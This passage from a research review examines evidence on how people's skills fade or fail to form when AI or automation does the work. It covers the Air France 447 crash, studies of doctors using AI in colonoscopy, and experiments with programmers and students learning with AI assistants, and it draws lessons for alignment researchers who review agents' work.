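A single test cannot show how quickly the pilots' skills had faded. To study how quickly skills fade, psychologists combine the results of many studies in which people learn something, stop doing it and take a test later, as Arthur and colleagues did in a 1998 meta-analysis. The earlier reviews agreed that people lose more skill the longer they go without using it, but Tatel (2023) points out in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* that they relied mainly on gaps of days or weeks. Much longer gaps are common at work. In one study that Tatel cites, only 5 percent of medical students could pass a test of first aid and basic life support two years after first qualifying.

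*Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025) covers 1,344 results from 457 reports. For each month without practice, accuracy fell by 0.08 standard deviations and speed by 0.06. At that rate, a person of average accuracy would fall to about the 17th percentile of the original group after a year. People lost half of the accuracy they had gained in training after about six and a half months, and half of the speed after about 13 months. If reviewing skill fades in the same way, an out-of-practice reviewer could review papers at nearly her old pace while making many more mistakes.

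These rates apply only to skills with a physical component. Tatel's definition excludes tasks such as reciting a recipe or answering a multiple-choice question, and it would also exclude noticing that a paper lacks a control. An earlier and broader meta-analysis, *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, found greater decay in tasks that demand more thought and in closed-loop tasks, which have a fixed sequence and a definite end, such as running through a checklist. Judging research demands a lot of thought but is mostly open-ended, so the first finding suggests more decay and the second less. These studies don't show how many months it would take for a senior alignment researcher's judgement to suffer.

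### Air France 447

The third fault in Casner's simulator closely resembles the one that led to the crash of Air France flight 447 on 1 June 2009. The Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. The BEA, France's air accident investigator, reconstructed the flight from recorders that searchers recovered from the seabed almost two years later. According to its *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), the captain left the cockpit to rest at about 2:02 in the morning, leaving two co-pilots in charge.

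Eight minutes later, ice crystals probably blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and the less experienced co-pilot took the controls. He made large, abrupt movements from side to side and pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed from 35,000 to about 38,000 feet and lost speed. Within a minute it was stalling, meaning its wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle to hold it up. Pilots recover from a stall by lowering the nose, but he kept raising it. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither co-pilot mentioned it. The captain came back about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected and did not identify the stall either. The aircraft hit the sea less than three minutes after his return, killing everyone on board.

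In the original fault, the left-hand display showed the wrong airspeed for 29 seconds and the right-hand display for at most 61 seconds. According to a simulation in the BEA's report, if the co-pilot had not touched the controls, the aircraft would have rolled slowly to the left with little change in altitude.

The evidence from this accident fits never-skilling better than the common description of pilots forgetting how to fly. Neither co-pilot had been trained to fly by hand or to follow the unreliable-airspeed procedure at high altitude. They had practised stalls only in basic training and in one or two simulator sessions at about 10,000 feet, where they knew the warning was coming. Nor could they learn these skills on ordinary flights, because crews did not fly by hand at cruising altitude. The co-pilot at the controls had logged 368 hours in the previous six months, but these included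 only 18 take-offs and 16 landings.

Some deskilling may also have occurred. An internal Air France report described some long-haul pilots' flying as poor and noted a loss of general aeronautical knowledge. But no earlier test shows that either co-pilot had once been able to handle such an emergency.

The BEA studied 13 incidents similar to flight 447's on other Airbus A330s and A340s and found no sign that any of the crews had applied the unreliable-airspeed procedure. Four crews did not identify the problem. All 13 flights still came through safely, mostly because the crews kept the aircraft steady or descended a little until the speed readings came back. Poor diagnosis was common among pilots, but it became fatal on flight 447 because the co-pilot also destabilised the aircraft. A reviewer who cannot explain a strange result can also stay safe by building nothing on it until someone can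 explain it, but a laboratory in a hurry may not let her wait.

The cockpit also made the diagnosis harder. The computers had detected that the speed readings disagreed, but the crew's screen showed no clear message about it. The flight director's bars disappeared and reappeared several times, at times directing the pilot to climb. When the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the computers rejected the readings that the stall warning relied on, so the warning stopped. When the co-pilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back. At least twice he reacted by pulling the nose up, and the warning stopped. A pilot judging by the aircraft's responses would have wrongly concluded that raising the nose was correct.

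Besides cockpit design, the BEA listed surprise, the breakdown of teamwork between the co-pilots and the industry's failure to learn from earlier incidents as contributing factors. The captain had left without giving specific instructions for the stormy area ahead. Airlines, Airbus and regulators knew that the speed probes could ice up, but had not noticed that crews repeatedly failed to use the procedure for that situation.

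A lower French court acquitted Air France and Airbus in 2023. In May 2026 an appeals court convicted both of involuntary manslaughter and called them "solely and entirely responsible" for the crash, according to The Standard's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* (2026). The judges did not rule out pilot errors, but found that the crew had not been sufficiently prepared for an "extremely complex failure", according to Dawn's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 crash*. Both companies said they would appeal, and analysts thought the ruling was unlikely to change regulators' views of the crash, according to Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026).

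Lost skill therefore explains the accident at most in part, and even that is unproven. The evidence for missing training is much stronger. For alignment research, the accident is therefore more relevant to newcomers who have never run an experiment by hand than to senior researchers who have stopped doing so.

### What regulators and airlines did

Aviation never relied on experience alone to keep pilots competent. US rules already distinguished handling an aircraft from keeping track of where it is. Casner and colleagues note that a private pilot can go almost two years without flying and still take off alone in good visibility, but loses the right to fly on instruments after six months. Airlines also regularly send their pilots back to the simulator for training and checks.

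After the accident, the BEA recommended that European regulators require regular exercises in recognising and recovering from a stall by hand, including at high altitude. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often when conditions allow, and its European counterpart gave similar advice. The US agency also issued a rule, fully in effect since March 2019, that requires airlines to train pilots in a simulator to recover from a full stall, cope with unreliable airspeed readings and fly departures and arrivals by hand. European airlines must cover how to prevent and recover from loss of control in their recurrent training, and their pilots normally take a proficiency check every six months.

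It is much harder to show that such measures preserve the skills that matter. Seven of Casner's 16 pilots said that their airline's recurrent training at least sometimes included puzzling instrument readings, but these seven did no better than the others on any of the three faults. Both co-pilots of flight 447 had done a simulator exercise on unreliable airspeed within the previous six months, but they did not recognise the problem when it occurred in flight.

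According to the BEA, such an exercise can fail because pilots in a simulator follow a set scenario and more or less know which failures to expect, so they get no practice at being surprised. In the exercise, the speed readings might disagree without any alarms. On the real flight, the autopilot disconnected and a series of messages about other systems filled the screen. The pilots had practised what to do once they knew the airspeed was unreliable, but had much less practice at recognising that it was.

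Inspections can also fail to show how crews normally fly. At the time of the accident, French inspectors carried out about 80 inspections a year at Air France, which operated 350,000 flights. Even when an inspection was unannounced, crews knew what the inspector wanted to see and generally did it. If a research laboratory told its reviewers when a test was coming, or kept planting the same three kinds of error, its tests would measure how well the reviewers prepare for them.

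Casner and colleagues still recommend more practice at navigation and diagnosis, and point to good evidence that computer-based simulators can help maintain these skills. *Procedural skill retention and decay* lists occasional chances to use a skill among the factors that may affect how fast it fades. But a convincing test of the rules would have to compare how pilots with and without the new training handle unexpected failures. Accident figures can't show whether the rules worked, because airlines were replacing the speed probes over the same period, so a drop in accidents could come from fewer frozen probes rather than better diagnosis.

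### Why pilots are easier to test than researchers

A pilot's task changes little from year to year. Casner's volunteers flew a 747 in the simulator, as they did at work, and a pilot who relearned how to navigate by radio beacon would have a method that still worked. An alignment researcher who goes back to running experiments by hand may find that the methods she knew no longer suit the models she has to judge. Some of her skill can go out of date even if she practises all the time.

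Pilots also have an agreed standard that anyone can check, such as whether an aircraft is within 300 feet of its assigned altitude. Some questions in research review have similarly clear answers, such as whether a test set leaked into the training data. But reviewers have no such standard for judging whether an honesty test measures honesty, or whether ten supporting papers are enough evidence.

The experimenters knew which altimeter in the simulator was wrong because they had broken it themselves. A laboratory can also test its researchers with planted errors, but only errors that somebody there already knows how to make. To test judgement on the fuzzy questions in a safety assessment, it would first need trustworthy answers, which would have to come from the same researchers whose judgement it wanted to test or from the AI systems they are supposed to be checking.

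## Doctors who used AI in colonoscopy

One group of doctors in Poland has scores from the months before they began to work with AI, whereas Casner and colleagues had no scores for their pilots from the years before automation. The doctors' task is also closer to reviewing alignment research than flying is. In a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a flexible camera to the far end of the large bowel and slowly withdraws it while watching the video for adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. Most of the picture shows healthy tissue. An adenoma may be only a few millimetres across, and a doctor who misses one usually never finds out. A researcher who reads hundreds of test transcripts to see whether a model is gaming the test also has to notice what is wrong in a long stream of material that mostly looks fine.

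AI systems for colonoscopy analyse the video as the doctor works and mark anything that looks like a growth. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. Across 20 randomised trials, AI raised the rate by about 8 percentage points.

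### The Polish study

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied how doctors who regularly used AI performed without it. Four Polish centres had introduced an AI system in November and December 2021 as part of a larger trial. The system turned on or off depending on the date, so the same doctors still did some colonoscopies without it. Budzyń and colleagues compared unaided colonoscopies from roughly the three months before the AI was introduced with those from the three months after. They excluded the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the introduction, to give the doctors time to get used to the system.

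Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and on average they had almost 28 years of experience. Before the AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 colonoscopies, or 28.4 percent. After it was introduced, they found at least one in 145 of the 648 colonoscopies they did without it, or 22.4 percent, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for the patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 0.69 times what they had been (0.53 to 0.89).

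The detection rate is the share of patients who have an adenoma multiplied by the share of those patients in whom the doctor finds one. Neither share is known, because nobody knows how many adenomas the doctors missed. If 40 percent of patients had an adenoma in both periods, the doctors went from finding adenomas in 71 percent of those patients to finding them in 56 percent, which would be a serious decline. But the detection rate would have fallen just as far if the doctors had stayed at 71 percent and the share of patients with an adenoma had dropped from 40 to 31.5 percent. Much of the dispute about the study is over which of these happened.

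### Different patients

Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, calls possible differences between the two groups of patients a major concern. The later patients were slightly younger, with a median age of 59 instead of 62, and doctors found adenomas in 36 percent of patients aged 60 or over but only 15 percent of younger ones. But 45 percent of the later patients were men, up from 38 percent, and men have more adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues reply that the larger share of men should have raised the detection rate, and that adjusting for age and sex barely changed the result. However, they adjusted for age only by separating patients under 60 from the rest, and they did not know why more than a third of the patients had come for a colonoscopy.

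Zhou also finds it unclear whether the later patients who had an unaided colonoscopy were chosen at random. If staff booked higher-risk patients for days when the AI was on, patients on the other days would have had fewer adenomas to find.

On 1 January 2022, Poland suspended its national bowel cancer screening programme. The centres used the freed capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, 734 of them with AI. Budzyń and colleagues accept that this could have affected the result. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, suggests in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that the heavier workload may have left doctors tired or short of time. But the study counted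 only diagnostic colonoscopies, and the screening ones had stopped, so the doctors' total workload may have grown much less than the study's count did. The change in patients may be a bigger problem, because those from the waiting list could have differed from the earlier ones in ways that age and sex don't capture.

When the doctors used AI, they found an adenoma in 25.3 percent of patients, which is less than the 28.4 percent they had found before AI was introduced. A separate randomised trial of the same AI system had found a relative gain of about 20 percent. That gain would have raised the original rate to about 34 percent, but it would have raised the doctors' later rate without AI, 22.4 percent, to only about 27 percent, which is much closer to what happened. So the figures are roughly what we would expect if the later patients simply had fewer adenomas and the AI helped about as much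 as usual.

Budzyń and colleagues read the same figures differently, suggesting that AI looked useful in earlier trials partly because doctors in the comparison groups had already become worse at working without it. A large American study, Dominitz, Gawron and McKee's *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (2026), makes this less likely as a general explanation. Detection at 42 randomly selected veterans' hospitals that received AI devices rose from 50.7 to 54.9 percent, while at 97 control sites it fell from 51.8 to 51.1 percent, according to Calafiore's *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (2026). The control sites did not get the devices, so loss of skill from using them can't explain the gap. Still, the Polish rate with AI is too imprecise to settle the matter, because chance could explain its difference from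 either unaided rate.

### Missing times, few doctors and outcomes that held steady

Doctors find more adenomas when they withdraw the camera more slowly, but Budzyń and colleagues had no record of withdrawal times, which they list as a limitation of the study. If the doctors had started to hurry on days without AI, they would have found fewer adenomas even if they could still recognise them equally well. Using AI might have led them to hurry by making them careless, but they might also have hurried for an unrelated reason, such as the waiting list.

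With only 19 doctors, a few people can also change the average a lot. The five women's detection rate fell from 37.5 to 22.4 percent, while the 14 men's fell from 25.2 to 22.4 percent, a change small enough to be due to chance. If the women had kept their earlier rate, the overall rate would have fallen only to about 26.4 percent, a third of the actual decline. The study doesn't explain why women would be more affected. Budzyń and colleagues warn that most doctors did too few colonoscopies for reliable individual results, though they note that only four doctors improved.

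The centres varied just as much. At the two with the highest starting rates, detection fell from 39.7 to 27.6 percent and from 29.4 to 21.0 percent. At the other two, it fell from 22.9 to 19.0 percent and from 21.7 to 20.9 percent. Shazia Siddique, a gastroenterologist at the University of Pennsylvania, concludes in UCSF CODEX's *AI exposure and clinicians deskilling in colonoscopy* that the best performers are at the greatest risk. Budzyń and colleagues mention another possibility, regression to the mean. A centre that has had an unusually good three months will probably do worse in the next three, with or without AI. This could explain why detection fell further at some centres than at others. It would explain the fall in the overall average only if combined detection at the four centres had also been unusually high in the autumn.

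Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, raise a different objection. They find a real loss of skill hard to reconcile with the study's other outcomes, some of which did not clearly get worse. The average number of adenomas per colonoscopy fell from 0.54 to 0.43, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). But that is a 20 percent drop, proportionally almost the same as the drop in the detection rate, so it is weak evidence that nothing had changed. The number of advanced adenomas stayed level, at 0.062 and 0.063 per colonoscopy, and the doctors found six cancers before and eight after. Siddique points out that cancers and large growths are much easier to see than small ones. A doctor who had become less attentive would probably still find them.

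Among patients in whom the doctors found any adenomas, they found an average of 1.91 before and 1.92 after. If the doctors had started overlooking more adenomas, they should also have found fewer in patients who had several, and this average should have fallen. It didn't, which is slightly better evidence for a change in patients than for a change in doctors. However, the margin of error is about 0.35 either way, so the average could easily have fallen moderately without the study detecting it.

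### Studies from Japan and Norway

Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed doctors from January 2021 to December 2023 at a Japanese centre that had installed AI in half of its examination rooms. Okumura and colleagues compared 2,356 colonoscopies with AI to 2,356 without, matched so that the patients were similar. They classed doctors as high detectors if their adenoma detection rate before the AI arrived was at least 25 percent, and as low detectors otherwise. They tracked each group with a running total that rises when doctors do better than expected and falls when they do worse.

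In the rooms without AI, the high detectors improved over the three years and the low detectors stayed about the same. An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this reassuring, but notes that the study covered one centre and that developers of the AI system were part of the research team. The doctors could also have improved for other reasons over three years. The study had no group that never used AI, so it cannot show whether they would have improved more without it.

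*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese data, notes that doctors found large adenomas more often in the rooms without AI, and found more than twice as many invasive cancers there. The letter suggests that AI distracts doctors by drawing their attention to trivial growths. If so, the harm occurs while the AI is on, and a test of unaided performance would miss it. But cancers are usually easy to see, so the large gap may also mean that the patients in the two kinds of room still differed after matching.

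*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, June 2026) is the closest thing to a replication of the Polish study, which Yuichi Mori also worked on. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp (a growth of any kind) at least 5 millimetres across, a measure that does not depend on laboratory results.

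| Share of colonoscopies with a polyp of 5 mm or more | Before AI | With AI | After removal of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Pedersen and colleagues had expected the doctors to learn from the AI and keep some of the gain, but they found neither learning nor deskilling. For experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after the AI was removed were 0.93 times the original odds (0.76 to 1.12). A lasting fall as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69 is therefore unlikely, but a smaller one is possible. For inexperienced doctors, the figure was 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34). Their apparent rise from 31.9 to 36.3 percent occurred mostly because doctors with high rates did most of the colonoscopies in the last phase.

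The Norwegian study could have missed the kind of decline that the Polish one found. It did not count polyps smaller than 5 millimetres, which an inattentive doctor would be most likely to overlook. AI also made no measurable difference to the experienced doctors while they had it, so they may never have depended on it.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish and Norwegian results differ because of timing. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so the decline may fade once doctors stop using AI. This would not explain why doctors in Japan, who also kept using AI in some procedures, showed no decline in the rest, unless three years of gradual improvement hid it.

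The evidence on newcomers is thinner. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors trained with AI scored better on quality measures in later colonoscopies than those trained conventionally. They studied only six doctors, using existing records. The editorial that accompanied the American study raises the opposite concern, that AI could act as a crutch for trainees and hide their lack of skill until it is taken away. The seven inexperienced Norwegians were not complete beginners, since each had already done at least 100 colonoscopies.

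There is little direct evidence from other fields of medicine so far. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of a loss of unaided skill only in the Polish study. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for people who carry out ultrasound scans, found no direct evidence of deskilling among them. Concern about deskilling in ultrasound is based on studies of other kinds of imaging and on general theory about people and machines.

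### Lost skill or lost attention

Deskilling comes from a lack of practice, but the Polish doctors still had plenty of practice. In the three months after they started using AI, they did 648 unaided colonoscopies, only 18 percent fewer than before. Osmani doubts that someone with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks the doctors may have changed their habits instead. *Procedural skill retention and decay* supports his doubt, since it found that even people who had stopped practising altogether took well over three months to lose half of their gain in accuracy.

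So if the AI did cause the decline, it was more likely because the doctors had stopped looking as carefully. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who get used to AI may become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they decide without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance across the screen when AI was marking polyps, and another in which people reading breast X-rays detected less when they expected help from a computer. Neither experiment tested whether these habits persist when the AI is off. Looking less carefully without the AI is also not quite automation bias, because the doctors had no machine output to accept.

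Paying less attention to one part of a job may even be reasonable. van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the Polish study, call this "skill reallocation". A doctor who can count on the AI to spot polyps might pay less attention to each frame and more to exposing the whole surface of the bowel. They think this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills needed when the AI is missing or wrong. Their account is plausible, but the Polish study has no data on whether doctors exposed more of the bowel. If they did, it did not raise their detection rate with AI above their unaided rate from before AI was introduced.

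The Polish study is fairly good evidence that detection without AI fell at these four centres that winter. It is weak evidence that AI caused the fall, and weaker still that the doctors had lost a skill. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń and colleagues describe the study as hypothesis-generating and ask for rigorous trials to find out whether the effect is real.

One proposed test is a randomised crossover trial, in which doctors work with and without AI in random order. The results could be distorted if the effects of AI last, because doctors who started with AI would carry those effects into their period without it. A simpler design would assign doctors at random to use AI every day, on alternate days or never, and compare their unaided detection rates after three months and again after a year. Changes in the season or the waiting list would then affect all three groups alike. To have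 an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in the detection rate from 28.4 to 22.4 percent, each group would need about 820 unaided colonoscopies, and more than that if, as tends to happen, colonoscopies by the same doctor have similar results.

The trial would also have to separate skill from attention. All the doctors could watch the same recorded colonoscopies containing known adenomas, once at their normal pace and once after being told to search as carefully as they can. Doctors who had only grown careless should do well when they try, while those who had lost the skill would still miss adenomas. Recordings can't test how well a doctor handles the camera, so the trial would also need withdrawal times and results from real patients.

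The absence of a lasting decline in Norway is only mildly reassuring for alignment research. The AI in these studies marked possible growths on a screen while the doctor still did the whole examination. A researcher who delegates an experiment to an agent gives up far more of the practice, and may do so for years. She also can't check her judgment of an argument with a laboratory test, as a doctor can with a growth.

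An AI company running the trial could avoid the hospital's problem of changing patients by giving every reviewer the same papers with the same planted errors. Finding a comparison group would be difficult, because some researchers would have to keep running their experiments without agents while their colleagues moved several times faster.

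## Programmers who learned with and without AI

A comparison group is much easier to find when people are learning something small and new, because the experiment can take just an hour and nobody falls behind their colleagues. Such experiments can also test for never-skilling, which the Polish study could not do because its doctors had learned the job long before the AI arrived.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested this on people who already knew how to program. They did the research at Anthropic, which sells coding assistants and so had little commercial reason to want their result.

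### An hour with an unfamiliar library

The 52 participants programmed in Python at least once a week and had tried AI coding assistants, but had never used Trio. Trio is a library, a package of ready-made code, for writing programs that do several things at once. Programmers often have to learn a new library at work, and this one involves ideas that they wouldn't know just from knowing Python well.

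After a short warm-up without AI, everyone had up to 35 minutes to write two pieces of code: a timer that printed each passing second while other functions ran, and then a function that retrieved records and handled missing ones. Half of them, chosen at random, also had a chat assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. It could see their code and would write a correct solution to either task if they asked. Then, without AI, everyone took a 14-question quiz on Trio. They knew a quiz was coming, but Shen and Tamkin had also asked them to work as fast as they could on the tasks.

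In the first pilot, 35 percent of the no-AI group used AI anyway, and about a quarter did so in the second pilot despite explicit warnings. Shen and Tamkin then moved to a platform where they could watch recordings of participants' screens. An AI company that asked some of its researchers to work without agents would probably need to check that they complied, too.

The group with AI averaged 50 percent on the quiz and the group without it 67 percent, according to Anthropic's summary. The summary calls this "17% lower", but the gap is 17 percentage points, so the AI group scored about a quarter lower. The paper gives a difference of 4.15 points on a 27-point quiz, or about 15 percentage points. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.01). The two averages were 0.74 standard deviations apart (Cohen's d). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person without AI did better than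 about 77 percent of the people who had it.

The AI group took about 23 minutes and the no-AI group about 25, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39). Some people in the AI group spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant, which used up the time they might have saved. Everyone in the AI group finished both tasks. The no-AI group learned more, even though four of its 26 members ran out of time on the second task.

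Anthropic calls the participants "mostly junior", but 29 of the 52 had been coding for at least seven years, and only four for three years or less. They knew how to program but were new to Trio, so they resemble an established alignment researcher moving into a new subfield at least as much as a new graduate. The no-AI group had the higher average at every level of experience, so years of programming don't seem to have protected the AI group.

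### Why the debugging gap matters most

The quiz tested people's grasp of concepts and their ability to read and debug code. The gap between the groups was largest in debugging and smallest in reading. Shen and Tamkin had not planned this comparison, so it is less certain than the overall result. A plausible reason for the larger gap in debugging is that the typical person without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, while the typical person with AI ran into only one.

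Many of these errors were typing mistakes, but others came from misunderstanding Trio. For example, a function that has to wait for something runs only if the programmer writes "await" in front of it. Without that word, the program shows a warning and carries on without running the function. A programmer who has spent five minutes tracking down this mistake will probably recognise it next time, but one whose assistant put every "await" in the right place hasn't had that practice.

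Reviewing an agent's research is a lot like debugging, because the reviewer starts with a finished product that looks right and has to work out whether something is wrong with it. The researcher with the deception experiment could read the agent's script, understand every line, and still not notice that the test conversations also appear in the training data. If learning with AI harms people's debugging more than their ability to read code, newcomers may believe they understand an agent's work and still be poor at finding its mistakes.

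The quiz probably makes this job look easier than it is, because people answering a debugging question expect something to be wrong, as the pilots in the simulator did.

### How people used the assistant

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the people with AI into six groups according to how they had used it.

| What they did | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
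| Had the AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had the AI repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had the AI write code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

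The 12 people in the first three groups averaged about 33 percent, and the 12 in the others averaged about 69 percent, roughly the same as people without AI. This might seem to suggest that AI does no harm to people who ask it the right questions.

The experiment can't show this, because Shen and Tamkin randomized who had the assistant but not how people used it. Those who asked about concepts may have been better programmers or more interested in Trio. Those who kept asking the AI to fix their code may have done so because they were already lost, in which case their low scores have little to do with the AI. The groups were also small, with two to seven people each, so one or two unusual participants can change an average a lot.

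Some people typed out the AI's code by hand instead of pasting it. They took longer but scored about the same on the quiz, so this kind of effort did not seem to help.

### When an agent writes the code

The session lasted about an hour, and participants took the quiz right after the tasks. Nobody tested them again a month later, when the AI group might have caught up or the others might have forgotten what they had learned. Participants received a flat fee and had no particular reason to need Trio again. The AI group used a chat assistant rather than an agent, which is the most important difference from current practice. Shen and Tamkin expect an agent to harm learning more, since it needs even less from the person.

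In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) gave 54 computer science students one of two AI assistants. Half had an agent that edited their files directly. The other half had a chatbot that couldn't see their code and gave only general snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write most of the code themselves. Both groups built a web page for a version of noughts and crosses on a five-by-five board. They then answered 12 questions about their own code, mostly from memory, and extended the game with only the chatbot to help.

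The agent group built better games in less time but understood their code much less well (d above 0.80). They did slightly better than the chatbot group at extending the game, apparently because they started from better code. When Balepur and colleagues adjusted for the quality of the first version, the agent group did worse. That adjustment is hard to interpret because the agent had made the first version better.

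The agent group did worse on three of the four types of question, but this is less alarming for reviewers than it first appears. The exception was predicting how the page would behave if someone changed a piece of the code, which is arguably the type closest to a reviewer's job. Some of the other questions were about which elements the code contained, which a reviewer can look up.

Reviewing the agent's changes didn't fully make up for not writing the code. Students who accepted the changes one file at a time averaged 78 percent on the questions, compared with 62 percent for those who accepted them without looking, but even the careful students scored below the chatbot group's average. These students too had chosen how to work, and the careful ones had scored higher on a web programming test before the experiment, averaging 71 percent compared with 60.

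### Schoolchildren, fractions and reading

The best evidence that the kind of help matters comes from an experiment with nearly 1,000 pupils at a school in Turkey, reported in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024). In each of four mathematics sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, the pupils practised on a set of problems, and then they took an exam without any help. During the practice, some classes had only their notes and textbooks, some had a chatbot much like ChatGPT, and some had a tutor that gave hints but not the answer. The chatbot and the tutor were both built on GPT-4.

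The chatbot improved practice grades by 48 percent and the tutor improved them by 127 percent. On the exam, pupils who had practised with the chatbot scored 17 percent lower than those with no AI. An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, gives this drop as about 5 percentage points, from an average of 32 percent of the marks without AI. The tutor made almost no difference to exam scores, despite the far better practice grades.

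Bastani and colleagues assigned whole classes to the chatbot or the tutor, so these pupils, unlike the programmers, did not choose how the AI would help them. But the tutor's instructions also contained the correct solutions and the mistakes pupils often make, whereas the chatbot got the answer right only about half the time. Bastani and colleagues think the pupils who used the chatbot did worse mainly because they relied on it for answers. Their most common message to it was "What is the answer?", and their exam results were not clearly worse on the kinds of problem the chatbot tended to get wrong.

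AI help can also be better than none. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* (2024) reports an experiment with 274 people who practised mathematics. Those who got help written by ChatGPT had learning gains of 17 percent, compared with 1.85 percent for those who got no help. The Turkish pupils without AI had their notes and textbooks, so that study compared AI with a stronger alternative.

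*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, April 2026) reports three short experiments with 1,222 adults in total. Participants worked through a series of problems, and some participants had an AI assistant that already had the answers. The assistant then became unavailable without warning, and everyone worked on three more problems alone.

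In the first experiment, people who had used AI solved 57 percent of these last fraction problems, compared with 74 percent for the others. But Liu and colleagues had excluded people who solved too few of the earlier problems, and weak participants with AI could pass that filter by asking for the answers. In the second experiment, they instead screened people with a test before anyone could use AI, and the gap was smaller, with 71 percent solved by people who had used AI and 77 percent by the others. In the third, on reading comprehension, the scores were 76 and 89 percent. People who had used AI also skipped more problems, although in the second experiment that difference was small enough to be due to chance.

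The control group had practiced more that day, and some of the AI group stopped trying. This looks more like the loss of attention that may explain the Polish results than like a loss of skill, since adults seem unlikely to have lost their ability to handle fractions in 15 minutes.

Losses in the second experiment were concentrated among the 61 percent of AI users who said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65 percent of the final problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76 percent, about the same as the control group. Participants had again chosen how to use the assistant. Those who had access to it but reported not using it solved 89 percent, 12 points more than the control group, most likely because people who were good at fractions saw no need for it. Similar self-selection could explain some of the difference between the hint and answer groups.

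### Workers who kept what they learned

By contrast, customer-service workers who had been using an AI system continued to outperform colleagues who had never had it, even when the system broke down, according to NBER's *The Economics of Generative AI*. The system was trained on successful conversations and suggested what to say as workers answered questions by chat. The advantage during breakdowns was larger for workers who had used the system longer and for those who had followed its suggestions more closely. The breakdowns were not a planned experiment, but the results come from people doing their real jobs after months of using the system.

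*When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) describes a three-month randomised experiment by Autor and colleagues in which practising patent lawyers wrote better drafts with AI. On a later task without AI, senior lawyers who had used it did better than the control group, but junior lawyers who had used it did not, on average. The juniors' work was more often either good or poor, which suggests that some had learned from the AI and others had relied on it instead of learning.

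Yao's own study covers a much longer period, following 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for practising and competing at programming problems, from 2018 to 2025. Yao could not see who used AI, so he looked for signs of it in users' practice, such as solving more problems at the first attempt and making fewer quick corrections after a failure. Among users who had never reached the finals of two major contests that ban AI, those with stronger signs of AI use improved less. Users whose signs were one standard deviation stronger gained about 18 fewer rating points, when the average gain was 300. Among users who had reached those finals, there was no clear relationship.

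Within one of the contests, the relationship was reversed among people who had started competing after AI coding tools appeared. Those whose practice had shifted most towards the AI pattern were on teams that solved slightly more problems. Yao's explanation is that people who let AI replace their practice fail the qualifying rounds, so the finalists are mostly people who use AI and still practise.

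This would fit the lawyers well, but the evidence linking it to AI is weak. Users who joined Codeforces shortly before the AI tools arrived solved problems at the first attempt about as often as users who joined afterwards, when compared at the same stage in their careers. The shift was also largest on hard problems, where AI helped least. Yao calls the contrast between finalists and other users suggestive, and it weakens or disappears when the sample is selected in some other ways.

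### What could explain the mixed results

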